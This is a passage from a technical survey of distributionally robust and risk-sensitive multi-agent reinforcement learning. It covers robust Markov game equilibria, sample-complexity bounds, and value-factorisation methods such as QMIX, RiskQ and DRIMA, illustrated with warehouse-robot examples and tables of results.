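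| Agent's training method | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Robust-MADDPG | 5.2 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Robustness hurt performance when the rewards were accurate, since the robust agent spent less than a third as long on the target as the others. With the strongest noise, it spent about four times as long there as they did, and M3DDPG's protection against other agents gave almost no benefit.

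In a cooperative game, three agents had to cover three landmarks. Without noise, all three methods succeeded almost every time, but under strong noise Robust-MADDPG did much better. In a third game, two agents had to reach a target while misleading an opponent about its location. Against a robust opponent without noise, robust agents succeeded 83 per cent of the time and MADDPG agents 87 per cent. Under the strongest noise, these rates fell to 73 and 61 per cent. In a chasing game, robust predators caught their prey more often than MADDPG predators, even without noise, but the results varied so much between runs that this difference is weak evidence.

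The noise varied randomly around the true rewards and was present during training, so the experiments show that Robust-MADDPG can learn from unreliable rewards. They don't test how well it performs when transition probabilities differ from those in training.

### Small errors and distant equilibria

A small error in the model often reduces a single agent's return only slightly. If a robot believes the jam probability is 0.199 when it is 0.201, it takes the short aisle and gets 3.97 instead of 4. But its choice may matter much more to another player. Suppose a second robot gets 10 if the first takes the long aisle and nothing otherwise. As the jam probability rises from 0.199 to 0.201, the first robot switches to the long aisle, which hardly changes its own return but raises the second robot's from 0 to 10.

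Shi and colleagues constructed a game in which the outcome changes even more. A fisherman plays against an agency that tries to prevent illegal fishing. The state is the number of punishments so far, and the fisherman loses the licence at 100. One parameter of the environment is 0.049 in city A and 0.051 in city B. The equilibrium policies for city B lead to no punishments, while those for city A lead to the loss of the licence. The robust equilibrium gives consistent results in both cities.

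This stability has limits. If the first robot allows for an error of 0.05 in the short aisle's jam probability, it takes the long aisle at nominal probabilities of both 0.199 and 0.201. But it switches aisles at 0.15, so the second robot's return jumps between nominal probabilities of 0.149 and 0.151 instead. A robust equilibrium guarantees each player i an expected return of at least Wᵢ in every environment in that player's ambiguity set, as long as the other players keep to their policies.

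### When each player plans for a different world

Players with opposing interests have different worst cases. Suppose two rival delivery robots meet at a doorway, and whatever one gains, the other loses. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes takes a customer worth 2 from the other. If both go, they collide, and the damaged robot loses business worth 14 to its rival. If both wait, the slower robot loses business worth 4 to its rival. In the nominal model, the two robots are equally likely to be the damaged one and equally likely to be the slower one, so both outcomes are worth 0 on average. Going is then better whatever the rival does, so both robots go.

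Now suppose the ambiguity set contains every probability of being the loser, from 0 to 1. Each robot plans for the environment in which it loses, so a collision has a worst-case value of −14 for both. No single environment would harm both robots, but their worst-case values add up to −28, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Each worst-case payoff is 4 less than in the earlier doorway game, where a collision gave both robots −10, so the equilibria are the same. In two of them, one robot goes while the other waits. If each robot plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they collide.

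In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, Roch and Wang (2026) note that this equality generally fails in robust games. At the doorway, the first robot can guarantee itself only −3.3 in its worst case, and the second can only hold it to 3.3. In the nominal game, both values are 0.

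Robustness also makes equilibria harder to compute. Linear programming solves ordinary two-player zero-sum games efficiently, but McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This holds even if the game lasts one round, only the rewards are uncertain, and the adversary chooses them separately for each joint action. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary general-sum game is among the hardest of them.

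The proof turns any two-player game, with payoff tables A and B, into a robust zero-sum game. It defines the nominal rewards and ambiguity sets so that the first player's worst-case payoffs are A and the second player's are B. The robust Nash equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, so an efficient method for solving robust zero-sum games would also solve every two-player game efficiently. If the transitions are uncertain instead of the rewards, two states and two stages are enough for the same result.

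Contamination sets avoid the problem because the adversary's contribution does not depend on anyone's actions, so the players' interests remain opposed. For two-player zero-sum games with these sets, Jiao and Li give an algorithm that learns an approximate robust Nash equilibrium. Teams are also easier to handle, for example with robust value factorisation, because players with the same rewards and ambiguity set share their worst case.

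### Robustness as a penalty on the policy

McMahan and colleagues also found a larger class of tractable games by rewriting uncertainty about rewards as a penalty. Suppose a robot has two actions with a nominal reward of 5 each, and the errors e₁ and e₂ in these rewards satisfy e₁² + e₂² ≤ 4. If the robot always takes the same action, the adversary concentrates the whole error on it, and the worst-case expected reward is 3. If the robot tosses a coin, the adversary has to spread the error over both actions, and the worst-case expected reward is about 3.6. In general, the penalty for choosing the actions with probabilities π₁ and π₂ is 2 · √(π₁² + π₂²), which is smallest when both probabilities are one half.

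Such a penalty is called a regulariser, and many training methods already add one to the objective, for example to encourage exploration or stabilise learning. McMahan and colleagues prove that for s-rectangular reward sets, under their conditions for existence, the robust Nash equilibria of a game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the nominal game with a suitable regulariser. Algorithms for regularised games can therefore solve robust ones. For ball-shaped sets, the radius determines how strong the penalty is. A similar equivalence holds for uncertain transitions, but there the penalty also depends on the value of future states.

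The penalty does not always encourage caution. If each of the two rewards could be wrong by up to 2, independently of the other, every policy would lose exactly 2, so the robot would have no reason to change its behaviour.

Entropy regularisation, a common method that favours random policies, also corresponds to a robust game. But in that game, the possible error in an action's reward depends on how often the player chooses the action. Errors in a simulator don't normally depend on this, so designers can't use the equivalence to determine which real errors their agents can withstand.

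Two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards become tractable when the penalty is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the player's own policy and one that depends only on the opponent's. The second part does not affect the player's decision because the player cannot influence it. Without it, the regularised game is zero-sum again, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time if the parts are strongly convex and can be computed efficiently. McMahan and colleagues show that several common ball-shaped uncertainty sets allow a polynomial-time solution. The penalty does not split this way at the doorway. The robots collide only if both go, so the expected loss contains the product of their probabilities of going.

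### Games without an end

A warehouse may operate for years, and discounting gives its later deliveries very little weight. Roch and Wang instead measure the long-run average reward per step. With this measure, a robust equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. They construct a zero-sum game with two players, three states and two actions that has no robust Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, which do not change over time.

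A tiny change in a policy can completely change the long-run average. Suppose a trip through the short aisle brings 7 on average but destroys the robot with probability 0.001. A robot that always takes the long aisle averages 4. If it takes the short aisle once in a million trips, it will eventually break down for good, and its long-run average is 0. This jump from 4 to 0 disappears if the robot can return to work after a repair. If each repair takes as long as ten trips, a robot that always uses the short aisle averages about 6.9.

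Roch and Wang prove that a stationary robust equilibrium exists if every state can be reached from every other, whatever the players do and whichever environment in the ambiguity set is the true one. They also prove existence under a weaker condition. Each player then needs only some policy that leads from any state to any other, excluding states that the game eventually leaves for good, and the recursion for the player's best response must have an essentially unique solution.

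They propose two algorithms for the first case. One repeatedly solves one-shot games, but it converges to a robust equilibrium only under additional assumptions about the game. The other gradually reduces a measure of how far the policies are from equilibrium, which avoids solving one-shot games. It doesn't need the additional assumptions, but it may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. A third option is to solve the discounted robust game with a discount factor close to 1, since its equilibria approximate those of the average-reward game.

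## How many samples a robust equilibrium takes to learn

The recursion for robust Markov games uses the nominal transition probabilities, but designers rarely know them. More often they have a simulator, and the agents must estimate the probabilities from its output. Most theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that takes any stage, state and joint action and returns one random next state per query. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of queries it needs to find an ε-approximate equilibrium with high probability. In such an equilibrium, no player can raise its worst-case return by more than ε by changing only its own policy.

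The obvious method is to query every joint action in every state until the estimates are good enough. The number of samples this takes grows with the number of joint actions, which is the product of the players' action counts. Ten players with five actions each have 50 individual actions in total but 9,765,625 joint actions, and adding an eleventh such player multiplies the number of joint actions by five. Researchers call this growth the curse of multiagency.

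V-learning, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this problem in ordinary Markov games. Each player runs its own learner, which tracks only that player's actions. The learner estimates how well each action does on average against the other players' current behaviour, and a single random next state gives an unbiased estimate of that average. Robust games replace the average with a worst case, which a single next state can't estimate without bias.

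### Why worst cases do not average

Wang shows the problem with two next states, worth 0 and 1 to the first player. The second player chooses with equal probability between two actions, one leading to the state worth 0 and the other to the state worth 1. The radius is 1/2, so the adversary can move half the probability from one state to the other. The worst case is 0 for the action leading to the bad state and 1/2 for the action leading to the good one, for an average of 1/4. A learner that ignores the second player's action sees only an even mixture of the two states. The adversary can move all of the good state's probability in that mixture to the bad state, so the worst case is 0.

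In the standard model, which has a separate ambiguity set for each joint action, 1/4 is correct. Even if the learner recorded which joint action produced each sample, it would still go wrong by using one sample at a time. Any rule that is right for these two joint actions must score the bad state as 0 and the good one as 1/2. For a third joint action that led to either state with equal probability, the rule would give 1/4 on average, but the true worst case is 0.

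### Four bounds

Shi and colleagues' algorithm queries every joint action equally often, builds an estimated model and runs the robust recursion on it. The number of samples it needs therefore grows with the product of the agents' action counts, a problem known as the curse of multiagency. Later work avoids this growth. Jiao and Li use a different ambiguity set, as does *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024). Wang's paper of November 2026 uses a different algorithm instead.

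The bounds below leave out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, H is the number of stages, Aᵢ is the number of actions of player i, and A\* is the largest Aᵢ. ∏ and Σ are the product and sum over all players. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per stage. D is the smaller of H and 1/σ, where σ is the smallest of the players' radii or, for Jiao and Li, the contamination level. The last column is for ten players with five actions each, H = 10, σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.

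| Source | Ambiguity set | Equilibrium | Queries | Queries per state in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, first paper | total variation, one set per joint action | Nash or CCE | S H³ D ∏Aᵢ / ε² | 20 billion |
| Jiao and Li | contamination, one set per joint action | CCE | S H³ D ΣAᵢ / ε² | 100,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, second paper | total variation, after averaging over the other players | CCE, defined differently | S H⁶ D ΣAᵢ / ε⁴ | 100 million |
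| Wang | total variation, one set per joint action | CCE | S A\* H⁵ D⁴ / ε⁴ | 8 million |

D limits how much future reward can differ between two states. With radius σ, the adversary can send the game from any state to the worst one with probability σ. The advantage of starting in a better state therefore shrinks with each stage and totals at most 1 + (1 − σ) + (1 − σ)² + …, or 1/σ. A larger radius lowers this limit on the differences to be estimated, so a more cautious equilibrium can take fewer samples to learn.

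Shi and colleagues also prove in their first paper that, for a limited range of radii and accuracies, some games need about S H³ D A\* / ε² samples. Their algorithm is therefore close to optimal, except that its sample count grows with the product of the action counts.

The contamination set requires the fewest samples because averaging over the other players doesn't change its worst case. In Wang's example with a contamination level of 1/2, taking the worst case before or after averaging gives 1/4, so single samples are enough. Jiao and Li prove a matching lower bound for any fixed number of players. However, the low count is of little use because contamination only shortens a player's planning horizon.

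### Wang's algorithm

Wang keeps the standard ambiguity set and replaces the single sample with a batch:

1. Start at the last stage. Nothing follows it and the rewards are known, so find a CCE of the one-shot game in each state without any queries.
2. Go back one stage and take a state. At first, each player chooses all its actions with equal probability.
3. Draw one action per player and query the simulator n times for that joint action only.
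4. For each player, find the worst case for this batch by moving a share σ of it from the best next states to the worst state in the game, even if that state is not in the batch. Then add the reward. Each player uses its own radius and its own values for the next states.
5. Lower the weight of the action each player took, by more if the result was poor. Divide by the action's current probability, so that results of rare actions count more.
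6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for T rounds. A player's average result over the rounds becomes its value for the state.
7. Do the same for the other states, then return to step 2 for the stage before.

When the agents play the game, a device picks one of the T rounds at random without telling them which, then draws each player's action from that player's strategy in that round. The device stores only the players' separate strategies, so no table of joint actions is needed before the last stage. All players share one batch, and the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of players.

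A larger batch shrinks the error but doesn't remove it. For the joint action that leads to either state with equal probability, the true worst case is 0, but the estimate averages 1/4 with a batch of one and about 0.02 with a batch of 100. Wang proves that for a batch of n, the average error is at most the spread of the next states' values divided by 2√n, no matter how many states there are. This bound makes it unnecessary to estimate every joint action's transition probabilities.

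The drawback is a stronger dependence on accuracy. The batch size and the number of rounds each grow with 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the queries by 16, compared with 4 in Shi and colleagues' first bound. If every radius is zero, one sample per round is enough and the extra factor of 1/ε² disappears. It is an open question whether a better estimator could also remove this factor for positive radii.

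Wang's bound is therefore lower only when there are enough players. With the values in the table's last column, it is 8 million queries per state for any number of players, while the first bound of Shi and colleagues is 2,000 × 5ᵐ for m players. That is 6.25 million for five players and 31.25 million for six, so Wang's bound is lower from six players on. In general, Wang's bound is lower if ∏Aᵢ / A\* exceeds H²D³/ε², which is 800 here. At an accuracy of 0.1, this threshold rises to 80,000, and Wang's bound is lower only from nine players on.

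These figures compare growth rates and do not predict running times. With Wang's constants, the algorithm makes about 35 trillion queries for six players, 100 states and a 5 per cent chance of failure. Shi and colleagues leave their constant unspecified, so the two theorems don't give the true crossover. All four bounds apply to tabular models, which store a separate value for every state, and not to neural networks such as those in Robust-MADDPG.

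### Do fictitious ambiguity sets describe the same risk?

In their second paper, Shi and colleagues center their fictitious sets on transition probabilities that are already averaged over the other players, which makes averaging correct by definition. The answer in Wang's example is then 0 instead of 1/4. They justify this choice with behavioural economics, arguing that people in experimental games are cautious about the overall result of an action, not about each possible move of the others separately. This supports the sets as a description of people, but it is not evidence that agents trained this way fail less often.

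The risk differs because the adversary can now imitate a change in the other players' behaviour. Suppose an aisle jams exactly when a second robot stops in it, which happened on 10 per cent of trips in training. A fictitious set with a radius of 0.15 covers either a new partner that stops on up to 25 per cent of trips or a mechanical fault that adds 15 percentage points to the jam probability. It doesn't cover both together, because the partner and the environment share one radius.

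Protection against changes in a partner's behavior also depends on how the designers model the game, because the adversary can shift next states but not immediate rewards. If the −20 for a jam is the value of the next state, the uncertainty set covers a partner that stops more often than it did in training. If the −20 is an immediate reward for entering while the partner stops, the calculation uses the partner's stopping rate from training, and the robot is not protected against that change.

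For independent policies and equal radii, the fictitious score is never higher than the standard one, because averaging over the other players turns every change the standard adversary can make into one the fictitious adversary can also make. A guarantee on the fictitious score therefore also holds in the standard model, but an equilibrium under one score need not be an equilibrium under the other. The definition of the CCE also differs, and Shi and colleagues warn that their sample count is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

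### Learning from play

Without a generative model, agents can learn online by playing repeated episodes of the nominal game. Theorists measure regret, the sum over K episodes of how far the agents' policies were from a robust equilibrium. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average distance shrinks to zero.

With total variation, learning from interaction alone can be impossible, because the adversary may move probability to states that never occur in training. A warehouse robot that has never encountered a flooded aisle cannot learn from its own trips which way to turn in one, whereas a learner with a generative model could sample that state directly. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, construct a game in which every algorithm's regret is at least proportional to σ · K · min(H,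 ∏Aᵢ). Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a similar bound, proportional to σHK, with only two players. Both bounds grow linearly with the number of episodes K, so more training cannot bring the average regret per episode to zero.

Both papers avoid this result with an assumption about failure. Farhat and colleagues assume that each player has failure states that give it no reward and that the game never leaves. Zheng and Lin assume that the worst state is always worth 0, which designers can arrange by adding such a failure state. The adversary then does best by moving a share σ of the probability from the best next states to failure. The worst case becomes 1 − σ times the CVaR of the next state's value at level 1 − σ, and agents can estimate this from states they have visited. The robot still doesn't learn what to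 do in a flooded aisle, but the flood no longer affects its score because failure is at least as bad.

Under this assumption, Farhat and colleagues' algorithm, MORNAVI, can learn a robust Nash equilibrium or CCE. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from all earlier play and calculates worst-case values for every joint action. It adds a bonus for joint actions that the agents have rarely tried, finds an equilibrium of the resulting one-shot games and plays it. The number of samples it needs grows like Shi and colleagues' first bound, which includes the product of the agents' action counts.

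Farhat and colleagues suggest that this product "may be inevitable", because finding the worst case seems to require knowing the whole transition model. Their second lower bound supports this by showing that in some games, regret is at least proportional to √(K ∏Aᵢ) even if the adversary cannot introduce new states. But that bound is for Nash equilibria, which theorists expect to take exponentially many samples even in ordinary games. For the CCE, Wang has since shown that an algorithm with a generative model does not need the whole transition model, but leaves the online case to future work.

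An adversary limited by KL divergence cannot introduce new states, so no failure state is needed. But it can make rare next states much more likely, and their probabilities are hard to estimate. Farhat and colleagues' bound for this case contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for ten stages. They note that the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability can replace this factor.

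Shaocong Ma and colleagues published an online algorithm in 2023 whose sample requirement does not scale with the product of the agents' action counts, but only under strict conditions. It assumes an accurate estimator of the worst case, and obtaining one is the hard part of the problem. According to Shi and colleagues' second paper, the radius also cannot exceed the larger of ε/(SH²) and p/H, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. With 100 states, ten stages, ε = 1 and p = 0.01, the largest permitted radius is 0.001, so the uncertainty set would exclude even an error of one percentage point in the jam probability.

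### Learning from old data

Sometimes the agents can't practise and have only records of earlier play. The records must cover both the equilibrium and what happens when any one player deviates from it. Otherwise the algorithm can't determine whether a player would gain by deviating. A coverage coefficient measures how much of this coverage is missing, and the number of samples needed grows with it.

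Farhat and colleagues compare two results of this kind for total variation. A 2023 bound by Jose Blanchet and colleagues contains both the coefficient and the product of action counts. In 2025, Na Li and colleagues replaced the product with the sum. But if every joint action appears equally often in the records, the coefficient reintroduces the product.

Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 possible joint actions. Only 40 of these differ from a given joint action in exactly one player's choice. If the equilibrium always uses the same joint action in a state, records concentrated on that joint action and its 40 deviations can be far more useful there than records spread over all the possibilities. But whoever collected such data would have needed a good idea of the equilibrium in advance.

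### Sharing data between states

Tables also don't work when there are too many states to visit. In Zheng and Lin's linear model, every joint action in every state leads to a mixture of d unknown distributions over next states, with known mixing weights. For example, the mixture for one joint action might be three quarters "clear aisle" and one quarter "crowded aisle". Each observation then improves the estimates for all joint actions that share a component. The regret of their algorithm, which learns a robust CCE, grows like dHD√K under an additional condition on the weights. This bound doesn't include the number of states or joint actions. In the general case, however, every combination of state and joint action needs its own component, so d becomes S ∏Aᵢ and the bound again grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* combines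 a linear model with fictitious sets instead.

In Zheng and Lin's ambiguity set, the adversary can shift each of the d distributions by up to σ but cannot change the mixing weights. The worst case for a joint action is then the weighted average of d separate worst cases, so averaging over the other players is harmless. In Wang's example, the joint action that leads to either state with equal probability could be an equal mixture of two components, one for each state. Its worst case is then 1/4, whereas an ambiguity set around the joint action itself gives 0. If the designers chose the wrong weights, such as by treating a crowded aisle as mostly clear, the error may lie outside the set however well the agents learn.

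## Risk-averse teams with a shared reward

A team with a shared reward has no conflicts of interest, so it only needs to find the best joint action. This is hard because there are often too many joint actions to compare one by one, and each agent must choose its own action without knowing what the others have just seen.

### Value factorisation

The value of a joint action, Q(h, a), is the team's expected return if it takes the joint action a after the observation histories h and acts as well as possible from then on. Value factorisation builds Q from one function per agent, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which depends only on what agent i has observed and its own action. During training, a central network combines the individual values, and the algorithm adjusts them all to fit the team's rewards. Afterwards, each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ, so the agents together compare one value per individual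 action instead of one per joint action.

This gives the right result if the individual-global-max condition (IGM) holds:

(arg max Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, arg max Qₘ(hₘ, aₘ)) ∈ arg max Q(h, a),

where arg max stands for the action or actions with the highest value. In words, the agents' best local actions together must form a best joint action of the team.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) meet the condition by adding the individual values. QMIX, published in 2018, uses a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so the team's value never falls when an individual value rises. The weights can depend on the full state, which makes QMIX more flexible than a sum.

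Neither method can represent every task. Suppose two robots at a narrow doorway share a reward of 8 if exactly one goes, −20 if both go and 0 if both wait. Going is better for the first robot if the second waits, and worse if the second goes. In QMIX, whichever action has the higher individual value for the first robot must also give the higher team value, whatever the second robot does. But IGM only concerns the best joint action, so it can still hold if Q₁ is higher for going and Q₂ is higher for waiting. QTRAN, a method from 2019, uses this freedom by learning the team's value separately and requiring the individual values only to match it at the best joint action and not to fall below it elsewhere.

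Finding a good joint action is still hard. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses why existing methods settle on poor joint actions. It proposes factorising the value function in several rounds, each of which must improve on the previous round's joint action. All of these methods maximise the mean return.

### Why the condition fails for tail measures

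Suppose two robots each deliver a parcel. The usual route always brings a reward of 2, while a new route brings 12 or 0 with equal probability. The team wants to maximise its CVaR, which here is its average reward over the worst half of cases. For one robot alone, the CVaR is 2 on the usual route and 0 on the new one.

| Joint choice | Mean | CVaR if the new routes fail independently | CVaR if they fail together |
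|---|---|---|---|
| both usual | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| one usual, one new | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| both new | 12 | 6 | 0 |

If the routes fail independently, both fail in only a quarter of cases. The worst half of cases is that quarter plus another quarter in which only one robot succeeds, so it averages 6. The team should send both robots down the new route, but each robot's own CVaR is higher on the usual one, so IGM fails. If the routes fail together, the robots' individual choices are also best for the team.

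The CVaR of the team's total reward depends on whether the robots do badly at the same time, so it can't be calculated from each robot's distribution of outcomes alone. The mean of the total is the sum of the robots' means, however their failures are related.

### CVaR for each agent

*RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to combine value factorisation with CVaR. Each agent learns a distribution of returns for each action and takes the action with the highest CVaR. A separate network sets the risk level at every step by comparing the agent's current distribution with its history. A QMIX network then combines the agents' CVaR values into one number, which training fits to the team's rewards.

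Qiu and colleagues point out that this number is not the CVaR of the team's return. The individual distributions are also hard to interpret, because the agents receive no rewards of their own and the algorithm updates each agent's distribution using that agent's CVaR value as a substitute reward. RMIX therefore guards against the low end of each agent's own estimates, which reflect both chance in the environment and the behaviour of teammates.

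In six StarCraft II battle scenarios, RMIX generally won more often than nine other methods, including VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. In one of the hardest scenarios, its performance levelled off after 5 million training steps, while a method designed for exploration needed more than 7 million. The risk levels also looked sensible in one recorded game. They were low for a wounded agent facing enemies alone and rose to 1 when the team was about to win. At a risk level of 1, CVaR equals the mean.

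These gains may come from something other than caution about bad luck. Learning algorithms of this kind tend to overestimate action values because they always pick the highest of several noisy estimates. Qiu and colleagues prove that lowering the risk level counteracts this bias, which would help even in a game without randomness. They also report that RMIX still did better than QMIX when tested with fixed risk levels from 0.1 to 1. Since level 1 is the plain mean, part of the advantage may come simply from learning distributions.

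### Distributions for the team

The DFAC framework, by Wei-Fang Sun, Cheng-Kuang Lee and Chun-Yi Lee, learns a return distribution for the whole team. *DFAC Framework* (2021) introduces two versions, DDN and DMIX, which extend VDN and QMIX. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a third, DPLEX.

DFAC splits the team's return distribution into its mean and its shape. VDN or QMIX supplies the mean, and the shape is the sum of each agent's deviations from its own mean. Since these deviations average zero, they don't affect which joint action has the highest mean, so IGM still holds. DFAC agents are risk-neutral because they learn the spread of outcomes but choose actions by the average.

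Replacing the average with a risk measure breaks the agreement between agent and team, even for a team of one. Suppose the mixing network doubles the mean but leaves the deviations unchanged. The new route then has a team mean of 12 with deviations of 6 in either direction, so its worst half scores 6, compared with 4 for the usual route. The team's measure therefore favors the new route, but the robot still prefers the usual one because its own distribution gives 0 for the new route and 2 for the usual route.

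*Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces DRIMA, which treats chance in the environment and the actions of teammates as separate causes of a bad outcome and has a risk level for each. One network takes the environmental risk level as an input and learns the distribution of the team's return. The agents' individual networks take the cooperative risk level as an input. A mixing network combines their values and learns from the team's return distribution.

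Ghaemi and colleagues report that DRIMA did best in StarCraft when agents were neutral about the environment and optimistic about their teammates. Optimism helps because teammates are learning too. Suppose an ambush earns a reward of 12 if a teammate joins and 0 otherwise, and the teammate, still exploring, joins half the time. An agent that judges the ambush by the worst half of its outcomes values it at 0 and gives up. An optimistic agent keeps trying, so the teammate has a chance to learn that joining earns the reward. If the zeros came from the environment, the odds would never improve and the same optimism would be a mistake.

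Optimism can also help when a partner is merely noisy. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) tests learners in a stag hunt, a game in which hunting the stag earns a high reward only if both players do it. When the partner's behaviour included 40 per cent noise, risk-averse learners largely stopped hunting the stag, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking learners hunted it more than 90 per cent of the time.

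Son and colleagues tested DRIMA in ordinary StarCraft scenarios and in three harder settings: heavy exploration during training, rewards that lead agents into poor strategies, and teammates that act randomly or harmfully during testing. DRIMA did better than earlier methods in all three. In 2023, *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* built on the optimistic side of this work by using risk levels to guide exploration.

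### A condition for risk measures

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, restated IGM for a risk measure ρ. Let Z(h, a) be the distribution of the team's return and Zᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) a distribution that agent i learns. The risk-sensitive condition (RIGM) is

(arg max ρ[Z₁(h₁, a₁)], …, arg max ρ[Zₘ(hₘ, aₘ)]) = arg max ρ[Z(h, a)].

DFAC satisfies this condition when ρ is the mean. Shen and colleagues show with counterexamples that VDN, QMIX, DFAC and DRIMA do not guarantee it for risk measures in general. RMIX satisfies it only when its risk level is 1.

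Their own method, RiskQ, works with quantiles. For each share ω of cases, it sets

ω-quantile of Z = Σ kᵢ · (ω-quantile of Zᵢ), summed over the agents, with kᵢ ≥ 0.

A central network learns the weights kᵢ. CVaR is an average of the low quantiles, so the team's CVaR is the weighted sum of the agents' CVaRs and is highest when each agent maximises its own. The same proof covers every risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, such as the Wang measure, which uses all outcomes but gives the bad ones more weight. It doesn't cover entropic risk, which is not such an average.

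Adding quantiles amounts to assuming that all agents have good and bad luck together. RiskQ can therefore fit the two-robot example exactly if the new routes fail together, but with fixed weights it cannot do so if they fail independently. If they fail independently, the 40 per cent quantile is 12 when both robots take the new route, 4 when both take the usual one and 2 when they split up. No sum of two individual values fits these figures. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that RiskQ cannot represent every distribution. They tried three more flexible versions, which did worse in StarCraft.

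They also tested RiskQ in games where the danger is explicit. In one, two agents have to reach a goal beside a cliff. They lose 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and RiskQ earned the highest returns on both maps. In another, two cars drive to a goal together and may crash if they go too fast. When speeding always caused a crash, RiskQ used CVaR over the worst fifth of outcomes and had fewer crashes and higher returns than the other methods. It also did better on both measures in a milder version, where it maximised the mean, so some of its advantage comes from its architecture rather than from risk aversion.

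When about half the agents used a different risk measure from the rest, performance fell in most scenarios. This supports using one measure throughout a team, at least with RiskQ.

### What win rates leave out

StarCraft win rates make up much of the evidence for RMIX, DRIMA and RiskQ, but they provide little evidence about tail risk. If only winning or losing counts, a team that wins more often never has a lower CVaR at any level. For example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a team that wins 90 per cent of its games has a CVaR of 0.5 over its worst fifth of games, because half of those are losses. At 95 per cent, the CVaR is 0.75. Risk-averse and risk-neutral teams would therefore both try to win as often as possible.

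Shen and colleagues address this objection. By risk they mean uncertainty about outcomes, not harmful events, and StarCraft has much of this uncertainty because agents see only part of the battlefield and cannot predict one another. They suggest that risk-averse agents win more because these agents try to stay alive longer, which happens to help in this game. If so, caution is a useful rule of thumb for improving the average result.

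The Wang measure of returns and win rates also improved during training in two StarCraft scenarios, which shows that RiskQ made progress on its own objective. The crash counts are closer to what a designer would want to know, though they are also averages. Reporting every method's mean return over its worst tenth of test runs would be a more direct test.

Outside games, *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the risk-sensitive condition to small power grids that share energy. It adapts the condition to an algorithm related to IPPO that trains with central information. *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, warns that reweighting returns may disrupt cooperation.

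### Guarding a team against a changed environment

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) still maximize the mean return, but they plan for errors in the simulator by taking the worst case over an ambiguity set of transition probabilities. Here, too, the agents' individual choices can conflict with the team's.

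Suppose the first robot can take short aisle A and the second robot can take short aisle B. A maintenance van blocks one of these aisles, but nobody knows which. The reward is 10 for taking a clear short aisle, 0 for a blocked one and 4 for a long aisle.

| Joint choice | Van in A | Van in B | Team's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| both short | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| first short, second long | 4 | 14 | 4 |
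| first long, second short | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| both long | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that plans for its own worst case assumes the van is in its short aisle and takes the long one. If both robots do this, the team gets 8. If both take their short aisles instead, the team is sure of 10, because the van can be in only one of them.

The robust condition, DrIGM, requires that when each agent chooses its best action under its own robust values, the resulting joint action has the highest worst-case value for the team. Qu, Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds if all agents take their values from one shared worst-case environment instead of each using its own. Their uncertainty sets are rectangular, so the adversary can choose the van's position separately for each joint action, and a single environment can be the worst for every joint action.

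The proof assumes that IGM can hold in every environment in the set. For VDN and QMIX, it also assumes that the team's value has the form these methods require. The van breaks the second assumption. In the worst case, taking the short aisle raises the team's value from 4 to 10 if the other robot does the same, but lowers it from 8 to 4 if the other robot takes the long aisle. QTRAN can handle this case, for example by giving each robot a value of 5 for the short aisle and 4 for the long one.

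The algorithm changes only the training target:

1. Let the agents play in the nominal environment, with some random actions, and store what happens.
2. For a stored step, let each agent pick its best next action from its own values.
3. Combine these values into a team value with VDN, QMIX or QTRAN.
4. Reduce the result to allow for the worst case, discount it and add the reward.
5. Adjust all the networks so that their value for the stored step moves towards this target.

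Step 4 depends on the ambiguity set. With a contamination set of radius σ, the algorithm multiplies the next value by 1 − σ. With a total variation set, it assumes a failure state and uses the same scaled CVaR as Zheng and Lin's online method. An extra network learns the threshold needed to calculate the CVaR.

The main tests used SustainGym, a simulator in which agents control the heating and cooling of different parts of a building. Qu, Yeh and colleagues trained the agents in one climate and season and tested them in others. GroupDR, an earlier robust method, trains in several environments and guards against the worst of them. The average normalised returns over five training runs, when both climate and season changed, were:

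| Training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
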